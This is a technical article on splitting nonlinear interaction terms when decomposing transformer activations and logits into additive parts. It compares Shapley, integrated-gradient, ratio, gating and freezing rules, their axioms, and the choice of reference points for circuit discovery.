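# Splitting nonlinear interactions in additive decompositions of neural networks

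## What an additive decomposition is and where it stops being exact

An additive decomposition of a neural network writes an internal activation or output as a sum of parts, each assigned to one source, such as a word of the input or a component inside the network. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use such sums to ask, for example, how much of the score for the answer "Paris" came from the word "France". Some operations in a network pass a sum of parts along exactly, but others mix the parts. The result then has no single correct division, so whoever builds the decomposition has to choose one.

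The network in question is usually a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

### The transformer as a running sum

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table. It then goes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and every block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this accumulating vector the residual stream. At any layer it equals

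x = embedding + outputs of all earlier attention blocks + outputs of all earlier MLPs.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of x with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, a raw score for how likely the token is to come next. A dot product distributes over a sum, so the logit is also a sum, with one term for each part of x. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full expression. If the embedding contributes 0.5 to a logit, two attention heads contribute 2.0 and −0.7, and an MLP contributes 1.2, the logit is 3.0. A decomposition whose parts add up exactly to the quantity being explained has a property called completeness.

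The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs simply add. For each position i, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query–key score between position i and position j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the key vector. Softmax then turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to one:

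aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ).

These weights form the attention pattern. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplied by one more learned matrix.

The MLP processes each position separately. Its first matrix produces one number per neuron, the pre-activation, and a nonlinear function turns that number into the neuron's activation. The activation then scales the neuron's fixed output vector, which comes from a second matrix. A common choice of nonlinear function is GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced it in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative inputs close to zero.

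Many newer models use a gated MLP instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions that project the input with two matrices, apply a nonlinear function to one projection, and multiply the two results element by element. The SwiGLU version computes Swish(xW) ⊗ xV, where W and V are the matrices, ⊗ is the element-by-element product, and Swish is a smooth curve much like GELU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU.

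One piece remains. Modern transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it, and again before the final logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) puts a whole layer into two lines:

x_mid = x + attention(norm(x))

x_next = x_mid + MLP(norm(x_mid))

In layer normalization, norm(x) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives as the form in Llama and Qwen, does not subtract the mean or add a bias, and it divides by the root mean square of the entries. So when we added 0.5, 2.0, −0.7 and 1.2 above, we assumed that the last normalization had already happened and that its divisor was known.

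### Which operations mix the parts

Multiplication by a matrix is linear: (x₁ + x₂)W = x₁W + x₂W. If the input to a value matrix is a sum of forty parts, the value vector is also a sum of forty parts, each of which depends on only one part of the input. Adding a bias nearly preserves this, but the bias comes from none of the forty parts and needs its own term. Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices of this kind, but five operations do not split this way.

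Every block starts with layer normalization, which is mostly linear. Subtracting the mean and applying the gain are both linear maps, so *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) can write the whole operation as multiplication by a fixed matrix, division by the standard deviation, and addition of a bias. The divisor, often called the normalizer, depends on the whole vector, so making one part larger usually changes every other part after normalization. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) divides every part by the standard deviation of the full sum. The results add up, but each still depends on all the parts through the divisor. How much this dependence matters varies. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) replaced the keys of six first-layer heads with an approximation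 that separates position from content, and typically only about 5% of the attention moved to different positions. This result is reassuring for the first layer, where the stream holds little besides embeddings, but it is weaker evidence about much later layers.

The activation function is the second place where the decomposition stops being exact. ReLU returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it is additive when all the parts are positive. GELU curves on both sides of zero, so it isn't additive even then. A gated MLP adds a further complication, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on every part.

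Query–key scores mix parts by multiplication. With two parts on each side,

(q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂,

and the middle two terms belong to a pair of parts. If the parts are a token embedding and a position embedding, the four terms are token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) uses exactly this expansion, which is exact as long as no normalization comes before it. Holding the query whole and splitting only the key also gives an exact sum, and so does the reverse. Splitting both at once produces the cross terms.

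Softmax is harder to decompose additively. The exponential turns a sum of score contributions into a product of factors, and the division that follows makes each position's weight depend on every position's score, so raising one score lowers the weight on all the other positions.

The last operation, the product of attention weights and values, is linear in the values when the weights are fixed. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the simplified models they study, which have no MLPs, and ignoring layer normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. But the attention weights were computed from the tokens, and a decomposition that holds the weights fixed leaves out that influence.

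In the table, each operation acts on two parts together, then on each part alone with the other at zero. The learned gains and the factor √d are set to one.

| Operation | First part | Second part | Output for both together | Sum of the two separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by 3 (linear) | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| RMSNorm | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| GELU | 2 | −1 | 0.84 | 1.80 |
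| Query × key | query 1, key 2 | query 3, key 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Softmax weight on one of two positions, the other scoring 0 | score 1 | score 1 | 0.88 | 1.46 |
| Attention weight × value | weight 0.5, value 0 | weight 0, value 6 | 3 | 0 |

The softmax row has an extra wrinkle. With both parts at zero the weight is 0.5, so some of the output is there before either part arrives. The general formula for what two parts produce jointly takes account of this:

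interaction term = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

For GELU in the table it comes to −0.95, and for softmax to −0.08.

### The product xy

The bottom row of the table shows the difficulty in a simple case, f(x, y) = xy with x = 2 and y = 3, where an absent factor is set to zero. The output is 6 when both factors are present and 0 when either is absent. Neither factor produces anything alone, so the interaction term is 6, the entire output.

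*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) calls a function like this a pure interaction, meaning that it depends on all of its inputs and is zero whenever any of them is absent. The paper proves that once absence is defined, any function breaks up into pure interactions in exactly one way. That determines the size of the joint term, but how to divide it among the inputs remains open.

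Removing each factor and measuring the change in output does not determine how to split the output between x and y. Removing either one lowers the output by 6, so the two effects sum to 12, twice the amount to be explained. Completeness does not determine the split either, because it only requires the shares to sum to 6, which allows 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or 10 and −4.

Knowing what the factors represent does not determine how to divide the 6. Suppose x is an attention weight and y is the content that the weight lets through. One could credit the content, since the weight only sets how much of it passes, or credit the weight, since the content was already present and would have had no effect without it. The function is xy either way, so any rule for dividing the 6, whether it splits the credit equally, gives it all to one factor or follows some proportion, rests on an assumption from outside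 the function.

The same freedom explains much of the disagreement among published methods. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe a network that recognizes a study room by the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 otherwise. With all three objects present, the score is 5. Three points come from the book alone, and the other two require all three objects. One established method gives the book a third of those two points, for a total of 3⅔. Another gives it both, for a total of 5, and likewise gives the desk and the lamp 2 each, so the credits sum to 9. Deng and colleagues prove that all fourteen methods in their study compute a weighted sum of separate and joint effects, and that the methods differ mainly in the weights.

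### From scores to a circuit

A decomposition gives every source a score, and researchers often use these scores to find circuits. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once, "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

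Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the search for a circuit as two stages, scoring the components and then selecting some of them. The simplest way to select is to keep every component that scores above a threshold. Hsu and colleagues keep the highest-scoring heads, prune the unnecessary ones, and repeat the search with the kept heads as the new targets. To compare their circuits with ones that people had found by hand, they moved the cutoff from the 90th to the 99th percentile of scores. Because a cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery, evaluates circuits at a series of size limits. A component with a negative score works against the behaviour, and Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking by absolute size alone often produces circuits that misrepresent the model.

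How a joint term is divided affects which heads a threshold keeps in a circuit. If two heads supply the factors of xy = 6 and the threshold is 4, an equal split gives each head 3, so the circuit loses both. Giving all 6 to one head keeps that head and drops the other, although the output needs both.

In patching, a researcher replaces a component's activation with its value from another input, runs the rest of the network, and measures how the output changes. This avoids dividing joint terms, but it measures only the effect of that substitution and requires a suitable second input.

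### Forward and backward decompositions

A decomposition can run forward or backward through the network. A forward decomposition starts with parts near the input and carries them up through the layers. In *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), each position can have one part per input token. At the start, the first token's part is the first position's whole vector, and the other parts are zero. Attention then brings in parts from other positions, layer by layer, and at every stage the parts sum to the vector the model computed. After the last layer, the dot product of each part with a token's output vector gives that part's contribution to the token's logit. Hsu and colleagues carry only two parts, the relevant part and the remainder, and repeat the procedure for each head they want to score.

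A backward decomposition starts from an output score and divides it among progressively earlier components. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) begin with each component's share of a logit. They divide an MLP's share among its neurons and a head's share among the positions it attended to, then divide each of those amounts among the earlier components that supplied the inputs. They repeat this until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

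Working forward gives the parts of every later activation in a single pass, while a backward pass explains only the score it started from. Both directions require choices about how to split nonlinear interactions. At a neuron, going forward requires deciding how much of the activation belongs to each part of the pre-activation, and going backward requires dividing the neuron's credit among those same parts. At an attention head, Hong and colleagues hold the pattern fixed, so a token that influenced only where the head attended gets nothing from that head. Chen and colleagues send a third of the head's credit through each of the queries, keys and values. They chose this split and report that their results are stable under other choices.

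## The rules for dividing an interaction, and what each one assumes

Two small functions are enough to tell the rules apart. One is the product xy from the previous section, with x = 2 and y = 3. The other is a nonlinear function of a sum, f(a + b), which is what an activation function computes when its input has two parts. The cube is a convenient f because it keeps the numbers whole. With a = 5 and b = 1, the output is 6³ = 216 and the parts alone give 125 and 1, so the interaction term is 216 − 125 − 1 = 90. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also use the cube to contrast two of the rules. An absent part counts as zero until the discussion of reference points below.

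### Rules that switch parts on and off

The part-alone rule credits a with f(a) − f(0) and assigns everything else to the remainder. For the product xy, each factor gets 0 and the remainder gets the whole 6. The rule assumes that a part contributes only what it produces on its own. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) applies this rule to the products inside an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and uses multiplicative gates to control what stays in memory. Its method, contextual decomposition, multiplies out each product of sums and credits a phrase only with the terms that involve no other word.

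The removal rule credits a with f(a + b) − f(b), the drop in output when a is removed and b stays. Each part gets full credit for its joint effects, so an effect is counted once for every part involved. In the xy example from the previous section, both factors get 6, so their joint effect is counted twice.

A telescoping sum adds the parts in a fixed order and credits each with the change it brings:

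f(a + b) − f(0) = [f(a) − f(0)] + [f(a + b) − f(a)].

The intermediate values cancel, so the credits always add up to the total, but the rule credits the interaction to whichever part is added last. If x comes first, it gets 0 and y gets 6, and reversing the order reverses the credits. Murdoch and colleagues considered this rule for activation functions but dropped it because the inputs to an LSTM gate have no natural order. They averaged over all orders instead.

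That average is the Shapley split, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the players of a game. For two parts it is the mean of the part-alone credit and the removal credit:

credit to a = ½[f(a) − f(0)] + ½[f(a + b) − f(b)].

For xy this gives each factor ½·0 + ½·6 = 3. With n parts, let v(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are present. Part i then gets

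Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The number of such sets doubles with each added part. Contextual decomposition never has more than four terms inside an activation function, which means at most 24 orders, so it can afford the exact average.

### Rules that use proportions and slopes

The ratio rule gives a the share [a/(a + b)]·f(a + b). It assumes that each unit of input contributes equally to the output, whichever part it came from. Researchers have also applied the rule to products, even though a product has no summed input. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) lists a version that divides a product's credit in proportion to the inputs of its two factors. For the plain factors 2 and 3, it divides the product, 6, into 2.4 and 3.6. The rule is unstable when the parts nearly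 cancel. If a = 5 and b = −4.9, the shares are 50 and −49 times the output. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the shares finite but leaves some of the credit unassigned.

Gradient times input credits a with a·f′(a + b), the part multiplied by the slope of the output at the actual input. This assumes that the slope stays the same all the way back to zero, so it is exact only when f is linear. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, so x gets 2·3 = 6, and y also gets 6 by the same reasoning. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, call this a "spurious doubling of relevance". They found it in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that multiplies its main signal by a gate in every block.

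Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight path from the reference point x′ to the input x:

credit to part i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the slope of xy with respect to x rises from 0 to 3. It averages 1.5, so x gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to y averages 1, so y gets 3 × 1 = 3. In practice, one approximates the integral numerically, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives 20 to 300 gradient evaluations as the recommended number.

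### Rules for products

The equal split gives each factor xy/2. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues obtain it with a small code change that marks half of the product as a constant. Gradient times input then applies only to the other half, so it no longer counts the product twice.

The signal-takes-all rule gives xy to the factor that carries content, the signal, and 0 to the factor that gates it. Arras and colleagues justify this by the purpose of a gate, which is to control the flow of information without being information itself. They also argue that, because a sigmoid gate is never exactly zero, the nearest point where the product is zero has the signal at zero and the gate unchanged. This argument assumes that credit is measured from that point, so the gate, which has not changed, gets none.

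Freezing treats one quantity from the forward pass as a constant and divides the rest. If x is frozen at 2, the product becomes 2y, which is linear, and y gets all 6. For a product of two factors, this is the same as the signal-takes-all rule. Freezing also works on any function of the form z·g(z). If z = a + b and g(z) is frozen, a receives a·g(z). Rezaei Jafari and colleagues freeze the sigmoid σ(z) in the Swish function, z·σ(z). The cube is z·z², and with z² frozen at 36, the parts 5 and 1 get 180 and 36.

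| Rule | Credits for 5 and 1 in (5 + 1)³ = 216 | Total | Credits for 2 and 3 in 2 × 3 = 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-alone, each part in turn | 125, 1 | 126 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Removal | 215, 91 | 306 | 6, 6 | 12 |
| Telescoping, in the order written | 125, 91 | 216 | 0, 6 | 6 |
| Shapley split | 170, 46 | 216 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Ratio rule | 180, 36 | 216 | 2.4, 3.6 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 540, 108 | 648 | 6, 6 | 12 |
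| Integrated gradients | 180, 36 | 216 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Equal split | does not apply | | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Signal-takes-all, with 3 as the signal | does not apply | | 0, 6 | 6 |
| Freezing (z² in the cube, 2 in the product) | 180, 36 | 216 | 0, 6 | 6 |

### Why integrated gradients equals the ratio rule on a sum

The ratio rule and integrated gradients agree on the cube, and the agreement is general. Suppose f(0) = 0, the reference point is zero, and s = a + b is not zero. At stage t of the straight path the parts are ta and tb, and their sum is ts. The slope of the output with respect to a is then f′(ts). Since the derivative of f(ts) with respect to t is s·f′(ts),

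credit to a = a ∫₀¹ f′(ts) dt = a · [f(ts)/s]₀¹ = (a/s) · f(s).

When a function f is applied to a sum s of several parts and f(0) = 0, integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns a part a the amount f(s)·a/s. This is the ratio rule, and it holds for any number of parts. If f(0) is not zero, the rule divides f(s) − f(0) instead. If the parts sum to zero, the ratio is undefined, but integrated gradients still gives a·f′(0).

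For an activation function with f(0) = 0 and a zero reference point, freezing gives the same split as the other two rules. Such an f can be written as z·g(z), with g(z) = f(z)/z, and freezing g gives a·f(s)/s. Comparing the three rules in this case would therefore measure only numerical error. The Shapley split gives a different result because it divides the interaction evenly. In the cube example, where the interaction is 90, it gives the smaller part 46, while the ratio rule gives it 36.

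On the product the ratio rule and integrated gradients part ways, since xy is not a function of x + y. It is, however, a combination of two functions of sums:

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²].

When x = 2 and y = 3, the product xy can be written as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The ratio rule gives x a credit of 10 from the first square, which is 25, and −2 from the second, which is 1 and has parts 2 and −3. A quarter of the difference between these credits is 3, or half the product. So if the ratio rule applies to sums and credits combine the way functions do, this product must be split equally. Arras and colleagues use the ratio rule for sums and signal-takes-all for products in LSTMs, which makes the credits depend on how the function is written.

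### The axioms and the rules that meet them

Four requirements, usually called axioms, recur in this literature:

- **Completeness:** the credits sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference point.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two parts never changes the function, and the two have equal values and equal reference values, they get equal credit.
- **Zero credit for an inactive part:** a part on which the function does not depend gets 0.
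- **Linearity:** the credits for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their credits.

| Rule | Completeness | Symmetry | Inactive part gets 0 | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-alone, each part in turn | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Removal | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Telescoping in a fixed order | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley split | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ratio rule, on functions of a sum with f(0) = 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
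| Gradient times input | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal split, on products | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Signal-takes-all, on products | yes | no | yes | yes |

The part-alone rule fails completeness only when one scores every part by it and adds the scores. With a single relevant part and a remainder, the two sum to the output by construction, so a completeness check cannot detect a poor choice.

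Freezing has no row because its behaviour depends on how the formula is written. The function y can be written as x·(y/x), and freezing y/x at 1.5 would then credit x with all 3 units of output, although the function does not depend on x. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) lists a further axiom, implementation invariance, which excludes such cases by requiring that credit depend only on the function and not on how a program computes it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family of backward methods that includes the work of Arras and of Rezaei Jafari, does not satisfy this axiom. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a circuit wants to know about the implementation, and two networks can compute the same function with different heads.

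The reference point (0, 0) and the input (2, 3) are opposite corners of a rectangle. Any path between them gives a complete rule if each factor gets credit for the change in output that its own movement causes, which is why so many rules pass the completeness test. A telescoping sum follows two edges, the Shapley split averages the two edge paths, and integrated gradients follows the diagonal. Signal-takes-all follows the edge path on which the gate moves first. Suppose a rule must satisfy completeness and linearity, give zero credit to inactive parts, and give no part negative credit when the function never decreases on the way to the input. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the rules meeting these conditions are exactly the averages of rules from paths that never double back. For xy, the condition on negative credit rules out a split such as 10 and −4, but it allows every division from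 0 and 6 to 6 and 0.

Symmetry narrows the choice of rule, but it is not obviously desirable when one factor is a gate and the other is content. Arras and colleagues tested the product rules on an LSTM that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences, in order of credit, and measured how the accuracy changed. Signal-takes-all identified the important words about as well as the removal rule and contextual decomposition did, while the equal split and the ratio rule were little better than deleting words at random. In Mamba, however, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got better results from the equal split than from freezing one of the factors. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Mamba method uses the equal split only at the gate at the end of each block and freezes the input-dependent quantities elsewhere. An LSTM multiplies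 by gates at every word, so an equal split repeatedly gives half of the credit to a gate.

### What Shapley's uniqueness theorem leaves open

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a joint result meets all four axioms, and many papers cite this theorem as the reason to prefer the Shapley split. The theorem applies to a game in which the value v(S) is already known for every coalition S of players. A network does not come with a v, and *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that anyone explaining a model's prediction must first define one. This means deciding who the players are, what it means for a player to be absent, and what value a partial coalition has.

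Changing only the reference point can change the split. For xy with x = 2 and y = 3, giving an absent factor the value 0 leads to a Shapley split of 3 each. If an absent factor has the value 1 instead, the four coalitions have values 1, 2, 3 and 6. The Shapley split is then 2 for x and 3 for y, and the total to explain falls from 6 to 5.

How to value a coalition is a separate choice. One can set the missing parts to their reference values, or average the output over all the data that agree with the parts present. Sundararajan and Najmi show how averaging can go wrong with the function y², which ignores x. In nearly all their data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, so the average output is 2.5, but in one very rare case x and y are both 5. Since x is 5 only in that case, the coalition of x alone has a value of 25. The Shapley split then credits x and y with 11.25 each. This split satisfies every axiom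 for these coalition values, yet it gives half of the credit to an input that the function ignores. Averaging had the same effect on a linear model of diabetes progression that Sundararajan and Najmi fitted to data from 442 patients. Seven of the model's ten inputs had zero weight but still received credit.

The shares depend on what counts as a player. Grouping the sources differently changes them, as the next section discusses, and so does cutting each part into m equal slices and treating every slice as a player. As m grows, the random orders of switching on the slices stay closer to the diagonal of the rectangle, and the Shapley split of the slices approaches integrated gradients. In this limit, the credits for the cube change from 170 and 46 to 180 and 36, although both pairs come from the same theorem.

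Integrated gradients also has a history in economics, where it is called Aumann–Shapley cost sharing. Once parts can vary continuously, infinitely many methods meet the four axioms, so singling out one method requires further axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi single out integrated gradients by adding proportionality, which requires the credit for a function of a sum to follow the ratio rule when the reference point is zero. They single out the Shapley split by requiring that, if a function increases with a part, raising that part's value never lowers its credit. Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in these proofs and in the original one for integrated gradients. The proofs rely on theorems about costs, which never decrease as demand grows, whereas a network's output can rise or fall as its inputs grow. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the result with the condition on negative credit described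 above. The repaired theorem is sound, but proportionality is the ratio rule stated as an axiom, so the theorem shows what follows from accepting the ratio rule on sums without giving a reason to accept it.

For min(5, 1) = 1, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because the second input stays smaller than the first along the straight path from (0, 0) to (5, 1). The Shapley split gives each input one half, because the minimum is 0 when either input is set to 0. (Sundararajan and Najmi give the Shapley shares as 2.5 and −1.5, which do not follow from their definition.) Both splits are defensible, and both satisfy the four axioms.

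### Attribution as a choice of weights

Deng and colleagues, whose study of fourteen methods the previous section introduced, write the credit of part i as

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·ψ(j) + Σ_S wᵢ,S·J(S).

Here ψ(j) is the effect of part j on its own, J(S) is the joint effect of a group S, and the w's are the method's weights. To find the effects, they expand the output around the reference point as a Taylor series, which is a sum of terms such as x, x² or x²y. They then assign each term to the group of variables it contains. They also prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory computed by switching parts on and off. For two parts, J(S) is the interaction term from the previous section.

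The table's numbers for the cube come from the expansion a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³, which is 125 + 75 + 15 + 1. The rules differ only in how they treat the 75 and the 15, which total 90. Part-alone gives none of the 90 to either part, while removal gives the full 90 to each. The Shapley split gives a group's members equal shares, so each part gets 45. Integrated gradients divides each term in proportion to its exponents, so a gets two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, which is 55, and b gets the other 35.

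Whether a rule accounts for exponents can greatly change how it divides credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x¹⁰⁰·y with both variables at 2. The Shapley split credits each variable with half of the output, while integrated gradients credits x with 100/101 of it. They regard the Shapley answer as unsophisticated because it ignores the known form of the function. But equal shares reflect the fact that the output vanishes if either variable is absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also cite an earlier theorem showing that the Shapley split is the only linear rule that divides every pure interaction equally.

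Gradient times input does not fit this account well. Deng and colleagues say it credits only first-order effects of single parts, because they take it to explain a linear approximation of the network. Applied to the function itself, it credits each variable with the term multiplied by that variable's exponent, without dividing by the sum of the exponents. The credits for a term of degree three then add up to three times the term, which explains the 648 in the table.

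Deng and colleagues tested the formulas by comparing the predicted credits with the actual ones for seven of the methods. The average error was at most 0.16% on polynomial models and 2.69% on small networks trained to read handwritten digits, even though the predictions left out all terms above the second order. They did not test the methods that pass credit backward layer by layer, for which the formulas describe only a single layer.

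The account leads to three principles: a method should leave almost nothing unexplained, give parts outside a group no credit for that group's effect, and distribute each effect exactly once. Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three, including the Shapley split and integrated gradients, which still divide the cube differently. Deng and colleagues think the best choice depends on the task, and they do not claim that satisfying the principles makes a method ideal. For images they lean toward the Shapley split, because integrated gradients tends to give bright pixels a larger share of a joint effect. The principles exclude the removal rule as a way of dividing an output, though it still validly measures what a removal does.

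### Reporting interactions as separate terms

One can also leave the interaction undivided and report it separately. For xy, this gives 0 for x, 0 for y and 6 for the pair, and for the cube it gives 125, 1 and 90. These figures do not depend on a sharing rule, but they still depend on the reference point.

With more parts, larger groups can interact, and an interaction index sets a maximum group size k. The Shapley–Taylor index reports the effect of every group of up to k parts and divides the effects of larger groups equally among their subgroups of size k. In the study-room example of the previous section, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the index with k = 2 gives 3 to the book and divides the 2 equally among the three pairs, so the arbitrary division is now among pairs rather than single parts.

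Some indices divide even interactions that they could report whole. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice to get a score for each pair. Under Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formula for it, when xy is 6, the pair gets only 3 and each factor gets 1.5 as an individual effect, although neither factor has one. They propose a corrected version that first sets aside the effects of single parts and pairs.

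Keeping interactions as separate terms produces many terms. Forty parts form 780 pairs, 9,880 triples, and about 1.1 trillion groups in total. Even a list of pairs is hard to turn into a circuit, because applying a threshold to the pairs selects connections but doesn't determine which components to keep.

A cheaper option is to report only how large the interaction is. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations*, run contextual decomposition on two sets of words A and B, separately and then together, and compute

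interdependence = ‖v_{A∪B} − (v_A + v_B)‖ / ‖v_{A∪B}‖,

where v_A is the contribution credited to A and the bars denote the length of a vector. The measure is 0 when the contributions simply add. With part-alone credits it would be 0.42 for the cube and 1 for xy, where the whole output is joint. In English text, word pairs with a close grammatical link had higher interdependence than pairs with a distant one, even among words equally far apart in the sentence.

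The measure has the same weaknesses as the decomposition it is built on. In *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up* (2020), a later version of the work, Saphra and Lopez report that the relevant part and the remainder summed to the model's output with an average error below 0.001%. But they warn that this figure does not include errors in dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions. Changing the words outside a phrase can change the contribution credited to the phrase, even though that change should fall mostly in the remainder.

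## Choosing the parts, the reference point and the place of bias terms

Every rule in the previous section needs a list of parts and a value that represents each part's absence. Whoever builds the decomposition chooses both before splitting any nonlinear operation. They also have to decide where the biases go, which are the learned constants that a network adds at many layers.

### Zero or the mean as the reference point

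Suppose an attention head writes 12 along some direction of the residual stream on the current prompt, and 10 on average over a set of similar prompts. With zero as the reference, the head's part is 12. With the mean as the reference, its part is 2 and the other 10 goes to the remainder.

Hong and colleagues use zero, since each token's part is its whole embedding. Hsu and colleagues use the mean in contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), their extension of Murdoch's method. For a head s with activation a(s) and mean activation μ(s), they usually set

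relevant part = a(s) − μ(s), remainder = μ(s).

Their principle is that the relevant part should be whatever one expects to have a counterfactual effect on the task, meaning that changing it would change the answer.

A mean reference hides whatever a head does on every prompt in the dataset. For the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store", Hsu and colleagues average over prompts in which three random names replace the original ones. A head that only registers that a name should come next behaves the same way on all those prompts, so its deviation is close to zero and it gets almost no credit. A head that tracks which name has appeared twice deviates more and does get credit. Both heads would get credit if the average ran over general web text instead, so a full description of a mean reference has to name the dataset. For a task about completing a year, Hsu and colleagues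 average over 100 sentences with impossible end years, and for one about Python documentation they randomize the variable names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, conclude that the reference partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

A zero reference misses different effects. If a head usually writes 10 and now writes 0, its part is 0, even though the drop may be what changed the answer. With the mean as the reference, its part is −10. A zero reference also assigns a part of 12 to a head that writes 12 on every prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component's output.

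Choosing a reference input poses the same problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline input on which the prediction is neutral, and says that most networks have a natural one. Murdoch and colleagues, however, settled on a row of full stops only after long experimentation and correspondence with the method's creators.

Even when the mean is put in the remainder, the part-alone rule still measures from zero, because it evaluates the neuron without the remainder. Suppose a neuron cubes its input, a head whose mean output is 4 supplies 5 of that input, and everything else supplies 1. The relevant part is then 1 and the remainder is 5. The part-alone rule credits the head with 1³ = 1. Replacing the head's output with its mean would lower the neuron's output from 216 to 125, and the removal rule credits the head with this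 drop of 91.

Most of the evidence on reference points comes from ablation, in which researchers replace the output of some components with a reference value and see whether the model still does the task. Besides zero and the mean, a common choice is resampling, also called patching. *InterpBench* (2024) provides a rare test with known answers, because its small transformers were trained to contain particular circuits. Zeroing components outside the circuit had significant effects, while mean and resample ablation had little or none. This favours the mean, but less strongly than it seems to, because training penalized any effect from replacing activations outside the circuit with those from other inputs.

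Results on ordinary models mostly point the same way. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that more components had to be kept under zero ablation to maintain good performance. Hsu and colleagues found that circuits tended to reproduce the full model more closely with mean ablation on the year and documentation tasks, but that it made little difference on the name task. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which studies string editing, the two references agreed closely for operations on two strings but not for operations on one.

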